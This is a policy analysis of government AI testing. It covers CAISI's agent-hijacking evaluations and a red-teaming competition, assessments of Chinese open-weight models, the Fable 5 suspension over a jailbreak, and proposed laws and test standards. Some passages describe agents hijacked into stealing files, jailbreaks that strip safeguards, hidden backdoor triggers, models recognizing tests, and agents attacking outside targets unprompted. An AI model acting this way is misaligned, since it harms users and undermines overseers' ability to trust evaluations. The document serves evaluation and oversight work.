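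CAISI described its first agent hijacking experiments in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with four settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. CAISI chose this model because it was among the best at resisting existing attacks, the strongest of which worked against it 11% of the time.

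CAISI and UK AISI staff then developed new attacks specifically for the model. They used some of the workspace tasks to design the attacks and saved others for the final test, so that they wouldn't measure success on tasks they had already used. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team hadn't designed them for those.

An evaluator who tested only the public attacks would have reported a fairly secure agent. The attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% because the attackers knew more about the model, which hadn't changed. A low success rate for old attacks may therefore mean that the developer trained the model to recognize them, so a buyer should ask whether anyone has tried new ones.

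### Why one attempt is not enough

An attacker can usually try again, so even an attack that works 2% of the time can be a serious problem. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and over 100 it is about 87%. The same calculation applies if a criminal sends one malicious email to each of 50 companies whose agents respond independently.

CAISI tested whether repeating attacks made them more likely to succeed, using five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

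The same arithmetic would have predicted a figure much higher than 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. Some combinations of job and attack must have been much harder than others, and many of the hard ones must have failed on every attempt. The arithmetic shows why a small risk grows with repeated attempts, but evaluators have to run those attempts to find out how much it grows for a particular agent.

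An average can also hide which attacks succeed. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and then demanding a ransom. The agent often ran a malicious program, which could start many other attacks. It stole data less often, but a single theft could do far more damage than many harmless emails. If a government publishes only the average, a company cannot tell which of these attacks it should worry about.

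CAISI later helped analyze a public competition in which more than 400 people attacked agents based on 13 frontier models. They made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success reveals little about its security. The large differences between models are more informative. Attacks that worked on the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones, but the reverse was rarely true. Evaluators can therefore save time by developing attacks on a more secure model and trying them on less secure ones.

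### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI has used both kinds of test on Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. It assessed three DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July, it published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. The table compares the September 2025 DeepSeek assessment with the GLM-5.2 assessment.

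| | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models assessed | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GLM-5.2 |
| American models for comparison | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 | Mainly GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview for capability; GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 for security and safeguards |
| Capability | Behind the best American model on almost every test | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
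| Hijacking | The most secure DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions | No hijackings with public attacks; more resistant to new attacks than other open-weight models, but less than closed American ones |
| Harmful requests | Answered 94% with a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | Refused most malicious cyber requests, but never refused to develop working attacks on software; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
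| Other subjects | Cost, adoption and Chinese Communist Party narratives | None |

The 2025 figures show a large gap, but "12 times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter to a company choosing a model. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

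GLM-5.2's results were much more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose and tried the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even then, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in 10 tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its refusals probably depend on malicious wording, in which case a person who presents an attack as ordinary technical work wouldn't need a jailbreak.

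CAISI used different attacks and different American models for the two columns, so the difference between them doesn't show that Chinese models became secure in ten months. The comparison with other recent Chinese models is better evidence, because CAISI gave them all the same tests in 2026. GLM-5.2 did better than the others on hijacking.

CAISI tried to measure GLM-5.2 at its best. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up the model correctly. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on.

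CAISI combines results from many tests to estimate how far one country's AI models are behind another's. It assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)), then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI can then find the earlier American model with the same ability as a new Chinese one.

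The estimated gap in months depends on which tests CAISI includes, however. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics test, level with the best American models, but only 41.7% on the private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Adding more easy mathematics would therefore shrink the estimated gap, and adding more hard programming would widen it. Reported scores on the same test can also differ. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but an assessment published later that month lists it at 24%.

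That later assessment, by CAISI and UK AISI, covered Kimi K3, a more capable model from Moonshot AI. The institutes published it on July 23, four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a full break-in in one of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step range. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards.

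### What a test can show when safeguards are removable

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it. A user can remove its refusals with cheap further training, or run it on a private computer without the filters a company would put around it. If testers find a jailbreak, the developer can't fix the copies people already have. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In September 2026, Hall pointed out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

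CAISI tested what people could get from GLM-5.2 by prompting alone, and did not test versions with the trained refusals removed. It therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The results still matter for users who don't know how to alter a model, but a government planning for a skilled attacker should assume that the attacker has removed the safeguards.

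Hijacking is different because the person running the agent wants the protection to work. A hospital that installs GLM-5.2 has no reason to remove its resistance to malicious emails. For open-weight models, hijacking tests may therefore be more useful than refusal tests. A company could use the results to choose a more resistant model or decide to stop the agent from sending files without a person's approval.

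Capability tests also give a government some warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, an open-weight model with the cyber skills of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. This is a rough projection from a few models, but it gives officials an idea of how much time power companies and hospitals might have to prepare for attackers who can run such a model without safeguards.

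Developers may be able to protect open-weight models earlier, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned something can't reveal it when someone removes its refusals. AISI tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and left other abilities intact. But further training could undo it, so the protection may not last after release.

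### Security tests and trade rivalry

A serious objection to CAISI's assessments of Chinese models is that the agency also has a duty to promote their American competitors. NIST lists ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the center's tasks. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The assessment covered the price of DeepSeek's models as well as their resistance to hijacking, although a higher running cost does not threaten national security.

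Congress has combined security and competition more openly. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid to remove. The committee treated the lack of a competitive American open-weight model as a problem alongside the security risks, and its first group of recommendations is about building one.

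The report also warned that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, because a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase that testers might never use. But the argument applies to any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including American ones, so it can't by itself justify singling out China. CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, but its GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't describe a search for any.

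CAISI's methods are the best reply to the objection. It described its setup in enough detail for others to repeat many of the tests on the same downloadable model, and it published results that favored GLM-5.2. By 2026 it had also dropped cost, adoption and political narratives from that assessment. UK AISI, which has no mandate to promote American companies, reached similar conclusions about the size of the cyber gap. European officials also have practical reasons to test these models. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that EU agencies were trying them on secure infrastructure, and that models run locally still need testing and access controls.

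The measurements therefore deserve more trust than the press statements that accompanied them. Their main weakness is the choice of comparisons. The GLM-5.2 security and safeguard tests compared American models that were all closed and had their developers' filters on with open-weight Chinese models that had no added filters. This fairly reflects what customers get, since people who run an open-weight model themselves often add no filters. But it can't show how much of the gap comes from the models being Chinese and how much from their being open. CAISI could find out by running the same tests on an American open-weight model.

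## Deciding what follows from a test and what to publish

UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest test network in 12 of 12 runs, but a government can't decide from that result alone whether to delay the model, restrict it to certain customers or do nothing. It also needs a capability threshold, a margin for error, a person or body with the authority to decide, a set of possible responses, and a way for the developer to contest the outcome.

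### From a score to a decision

Suppose officials consider a model dangerous if it can break into a well-defended network in at least half its attempts. Tests often understate ability, so officials might step in when a model succeeds in 30% of its test attempts, which leaves a margin for error of 20 percentage points. A rushed test needs a wider margin than a thorough one. The US threshold for cyber capabilities is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it has a sensible margin.

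After a test, officials could ask for a second test or a stronger filter, have the developer release the model to network defenders first, delay the release, or order the developer to withdraw a model already on sale. The milder options matter because an official who can only approve or ban a model will hesitate to ban it over a doubtful result.

A developer that disagrees with a decision needs to see the evidence, repeat the test and put its case to someone who didn't make the original decision. It also needs a quick answer, because winning an appeal after six months does little for a company whose competitors have released better models in the meantime.

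### Two kinds of error

If developers released 20 frontier models a year and 5 were dangerous, a government test that missed 10% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 20% of the other 15 would flag an average of 7.5 models a year. Three of those flags, or two in five, would be wrong, even though the test would classify most dangerous models and most safe ones correctly. It would also miss an average of one dangerous model every two years.

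Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. The table shows the effect of moving it half a standard deviation (a measure of spread) in each direction, assuming that the scores of dangerous and safe models form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged | Total flagged per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4%, or about one every five years | 37%, or 5.5 a year | 10.3 |
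| Original | 10%, or one every two years | 20%, or 3 a year | 7.5 |
| Higher | 22%, or about one a year | 9%, or 1.3 a year | 5.3 |

Moving from the higher threshold to the original adds only about three wrong flags for each extra dangerous model caught. Moving from the original to the lower threshold adds about eight, which is worthwhile only to someone who thinks releasing one dangerous model is worse than holding up eight safe ones.

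An engineer can calculate these ratios but can't say which is acceptable. A hospital that fears an attack would probably accept more wrong flags than a software company that wants the model to help fix its code. The choice is political because each kind of error harms different people.

If officials retested every flagged model and cleared those that passed, they would wrongly flag fewer models but miss more dangerous ones. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, wrong flags would fall from 3 a year to 0.6, and missed dangerous models would rise from 0.5 a year to 0.95.

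Real governments also know much less than this example assumes. Nobody can say how many of the models developed in a year are dangerous, and officials who stop a model may never find out whether they were right.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, although there was no public threshold or agreed procedure for doing so. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went only to selected network defenders, while Fable 5 had much stronger ones and went on general sale. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

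Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had called officials the evening before to say that its researchers could get around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. The Washington Examiner relayed a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump had approved the decision.

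Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could write the code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small older models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

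Officials had a better case than these comparisons suggest. Lawfare explained that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a universal jailbreak would have given every Fable user the abilities of Mythos. Amazon's technique was narrow, and Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal one. But an official who had just heard about one weakness might reasonably have worried about others. Officials also objected to how Anthropic handled the problem. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's view that this had lost the company the government's trust.

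On the public evidence, the suspension looks like a false alarm, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, officials either acted before CAISI had finished its work or gave more weight to something else.

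**The legal basis.** Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license to export something. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented. Lutnick cited a rule on exports that could help foreign military intelligence, and a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

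It is doubtful that a foreigner who prompts a model and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" it. Fable's users see its answers but never its parameters or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

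The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might extract the technology by training its own model on millions of Fable's answers. The export rules weaken that argument, because they don't treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later.

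Anthropic had no formal way to appeal, though Reuters reported that its technical staff met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Some observers suspected that the administration held a grudge, because it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

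On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published. The members asked what evidence he had, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and who could restore access. A settled procedure would cover roughly these questions in advance.

On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

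Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests too. A government makes the same tradeoff when it lowers a threshold, though for whole models rather than individual requests.

The episode also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed rating each one on four criteria, and is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

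- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale would shorten arguments like the one in June, but officials would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a product.

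Kessler defended the government's methods in July, saying that "is informed" letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary export licenses. He also said companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the June executive order, S&P Global reported. The government can therefore still act quickly, but developers know little more than before about what would prompt it to.

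### Proposals for a settled power to act

Anthropic objected to the procedure but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Two days before Lutnick's order, it had published a framework that would let the government block or delay them. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). After the order, the company repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took much the same view in comments to MeriTalk.

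Several proposals for such a law now exist. The table compares three of them.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines developers | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Outside testers, and evaluators based inside companies |
| What would trigger a block | Nothing | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Training that is too risky |
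| What the government could do | Penalize a developer that avoids an audit | Ask a federal court to stop a model's release or use | Block the training |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft **Great American AI Act**, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would turn CAISI into a regulator outside NIST with $100 million a year in funding. But no agency could veto a model, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out.

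*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) assesses a proposed federal framework, a version of which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. Bullock calls the framework the best federal proposal yet but opposes passing it as written, mainly because it would override too many state laws. He also finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate. CAISI could penalize a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice.

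Anthropic circulated its own draft bill privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. The bill would cover only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

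Safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order to block the model might harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

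In terms of the earlier example, this is a high threshold, so it would prevent most wrong flags but let through more models that are dangerous. A company that lost its main product in one afternoon would understandably want a judge involved, but Congress could give it a prompt hearing without requiring the danger to be imminent.

The bill is weaker on evaluators. They could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them, even though Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the bill, had called for such standards. Bullock expects auditors in this position to compete by offering low prices and lenient audits.

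Hashim does say the bill has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a bill offered as a starting point shows what a company is prepared to accept.

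**Amodei's November plan.** A month later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for considerably more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier progress. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

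The plan would let officials act during training, when a model can already cause harm inside the company. But Congress would still have to define "much stronger" and decide how officials should measure it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves, for example by supporting costly requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Terry also found little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

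The charge fits Anthropic's bill better than Amodei's plan. Under the bill, the company would have gained from weak evaluators and a reluctant court. The plan's waiting period would first delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's June framework would also spare most small companies. Even so, a leading developer has both expertise that Congress needs and an interest in how Congress uses it, so lawmakers should have people who don't work for such a company check the technical details.

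A compulsory test can also be weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another proposal, under which CAISI would have to test models before release but couldn't block them. Developers could release a model if the center missed its deadline, so a center with too few staff would let models out before it had finished testing them.

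Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are more open to such laws, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may resist them. In Europe, the Commission already has the power to restrict or recall a model.

### Publishing results

Officials also have to decide who sees test results. In the week that Anthropic released Fable, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the details. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the pause, which was to last while agencies carried out the June executive order. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models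 for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue its tests and share the results within the government.

After that, in July, the center published its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report is the only model assessment that NIST features on the center's page. The public knows the center's view of Fable's safeguards only through Anthropic, which had an incentive to pass on praise. If the center publishes the weaknesses of foreign models but leaves American companies to describe their own results, it will find it hard to convince people that it treats both alike.

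There are good reasons to keep some results secret. If a report describes an attack that a safeguard failed to stop, criminals can try it until the developer fixes the weakness. Companies might also give evaluators less access if they expected every problem to be published.

In the June dispute, officials may have had stronger evidence than Anthropic described, but secrecy kept people outside the government from knowing whether the order was a justified emergency measure, a mistake or a punishment. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Officials could have published all of this without revealing Amazon's prompts.

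UK AISI is much more open about American models. It announced its Zero Energy results, including a setup error, less than three weeks after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and it reported on its own July incident. It leaves out some sensitive details, such as the names of the two systems in its jailbreak comparison, and it may keep other results private. But OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to give it access, which weakens the argument that publication drives companies away.

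CAISSI could publish a good deal on the same principle.

| Subject | What it could publish | What it should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Success rate, number of runs, type of defenses and any faults in the test | Working attack code and flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Safeguard tests | How long an expert needed, and whether the developer fixed the weakness | The jailbreak |
| Weapons tests | How the model compared with trained specialists and beginners | The questions and answers |
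| Decisions | Who decided, what they required and their main reasons | Intelligence sources and companies' confidential data |

Some of this would have to stay unpublished until a developer had fixed a weakness. A time limit, such as 90 days, would keep the delay from becoming permanent, with exceptions for weaknesses that a developer can't fix, as in an open-weight model.

The government could also publish yearly totals without revealing a classified threshold. If officials flagged 10 of 20 models and later cleared half of those 10, Congress would know that the test was stopping many safe models. A count of serious incidents involving models that had passed would give some idea of how many dangerous models the test was missing.

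## Writing standards and agreeing on test methods

In November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes gave the same model the same school math problems, and their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) attributed the difference to how each team had set up the test. A government that has chosen a threshold needs a score to mean the same thing whichever laboratory produced it, and written standards are the usual way to achieve this.

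### How a standard is made

A standard usually begins with research on how to measure something. Someone drafts guidance, a committee revises it until most members can accept it, and a standards body publishes it. The standard may still have little effect until a law, contract or purchasing rule requires it. Governments take part in every stage but have more control over some than others.

| Stage | United States | European Union | China |
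|---|---|---|---|
| Research | NIST, including CAISSI, studies test methods | The Commission and national laboratories fund and carry out research | State institutes and companies do most of the work |
| Draft | NIST publishes guidance and invites comments | The Commission formally requests a standard, and committees of experts write it | A government-led committee assigns the drafting to institutes and companies |
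| Consensus | Private standards bodies decide, with federal staff among the members | National standards bodies comment and vote | The committee reviews the draft, and the state standards administration approves it |
| Publication | The private body publishes the standard | European standards bodies publish it, and the Commission can then give it legal effect | The state publishes it as compulsory or recommended |
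| Adoption | Companies choose whether to use it, unless a law or contract requires it | Regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal duty | Regulators can use even a recommended standard when they approve a product |

Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. At ISO, the main international standards body, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating national members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A typical ISO standard takes about three years to develop.

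The European arrangement gives companies a strong reason to follow a standard without forcing them to. A company that uses another method has to show that the method satisfies the law.

NIST's work on question-and-answer tests is a good example of the early stages of agreeing on test methods. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments from January 30 to March 31, 2026 on a draft for people who test language models. It asked, among other things, which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging. NIST didn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may never learn which objections it rejected.

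### Turning a promise into a requirement

Suppose a draft standard says that "the developer shall assess cyber capability". A developer could comply by asking a model ten questions about passwords. An outsider could check compliance with a more detailed requirement, such as the one below. Its numbers are only examples.

| Part | Requirement | How well today's science supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Test the version intended for release, with cyber safeguards off, on five unpublished company networks | Partly. Evaluators can build realistic networks but can't say how well the results predict attacks on real companies. |
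| Elicitation | Choose prompts and tools using other networks. Raise the computing limit until no more than 5% of attempts succeed in the second half of the budget. | Partly. Logs can show whether the limit was high enough, but not whether the developer found the best prompts. |
| Number of runs | Make 20 separate attempts on each network | Well. The statistics are standard. |
| Reporting | Report every attempt, including those that a technical fault ended, and keep full logs for three years | Well. An outsider can compare the report with the logs. |
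| Retest date | Repeat the test every six months and after any further training | Partly. The date is easy to check, but the right interval is a guess about how fast tools and attack methods will improve. |

A fixed computing limit would be simpler, but it could soon be out of date. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an international exercise in July 2025 in which doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) brought almost no extra successes. A year later, UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable newer agents appeared. A standard set at 2.5 million tokens in 2025 would probably have understated what those agents could do.

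The rule about the second half of the budget adjusts as models change. It also needs few extra runs, because an evaluator can tell from the log of a long attempt whether it would have succeeded with half the budget. Seah and colleagues used this method to estimate success rates at smaller budgets.

Developers should choose their prompts on networks that aren't in the final test, because tuning on the test networks can inflate the score. The international network of institutes, now also called NAAIMES, describes mixing the two sets as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the test items to adjust the setup and keeping 20–30% for the final score. That works for questions, which are fairly easy to write. But a developer that kept five networks for the final test would need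 17 to 25 in total, and UK AISI took five months to build one, Zero Energy. Developers would probably have to adjust their setup on simpler networks instead.

The small number of networks also limits what the result can show. If a model broke into all five on every attempt, the 95% lower bound on the share of similar networks it could break into would be only 55%, however many times the evaluators repeated the test. In 2026, NIST published statistical guidance on the related problem of estimating how a model would do on questions like those in a test, not just on the test's own questions. NIST tried the method on results from 22 frontier models and three sets of questions.

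A shared supply of networks, built by governments or their contractors, would help developers more than a computing subsidy. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on Zero Energy, all 100 attempts would total only about $17,000.

No clause can yet guarantee that a model won't recognize the test. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any time a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The clause also has no pass mark, so officials would have to set one.

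### NIST's guidance on models and agents

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, tells organizations to test their AI systems but leaves the method largely to them. In August 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft method for building such tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Under this method, an organization first decides what it wants to know, then assembles a set of tests to match. The method suits a bank choosing a chatbot better than it suits a government comparing frontier models, because two organizations could build quite different tests for the same model.

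The agency also tests models itself. In July 2026, it launched a program that tests them on data developers haven't seen, starting with models that work with both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

NIST's work on agents is newer. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, has three parts. NIST holds technical meetings and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can base standards on. The National Science Foundation funds open-source protocols, the shared rules that let different programs communicate. NIST also researches agents' security and identity.

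An agent's identity matters because a bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know which agent sent it, whom it represents and what that person allowed it to do. NIST took comments on a paper about agent identity until April. By October it had moved on to design principles, which Booth (2026) presented in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* as part of a series.

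Government agencies can move much faster when they write guidance themselves. NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) less than three months after UK AISI found its agents attacking outside targets. It lists ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators whose agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take. The practices include keeping evidence, checking containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government.

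All of this guidance is voluntary, so a developer can ignore NIST's methods unless an agency puts them into a contract. Federal law generally directs agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical.

### Europe's late standards and its code of practice

EU standards have more legal force, but many of them are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards were due in April 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. In October 2025, they agreed to shorten their procedures, partly by letting some drafts skip a final vote. The next month, the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, largely because the standards weren't ready.

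Frontier models come under a different part of the AI Act, and the Commission used a quicker process for them. The AI Office appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups on a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people took part, including developers, academics, civil society groups and officials from member states. The chairs published three drafts for comment and finished the code in July 2025, a little over nine months after the first meeting. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and some civil society groups complained that this gave companies too much influence.

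The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the one on safety and security applies only to the most capable. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to:

- publish a summary of how it manages severe risks, if one is needed to reduce them
- assess each model for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control
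- decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable
- send the AI Office a report on the model
- report serious incidents

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

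NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test is sound), external validity (its results hold outside the laboratory) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat it). These requirements are sensible, but two developers could meet them with very different cyber tests. The code is therefore closer to a general instruction to assess cyber capability well than to the detailed clause above.

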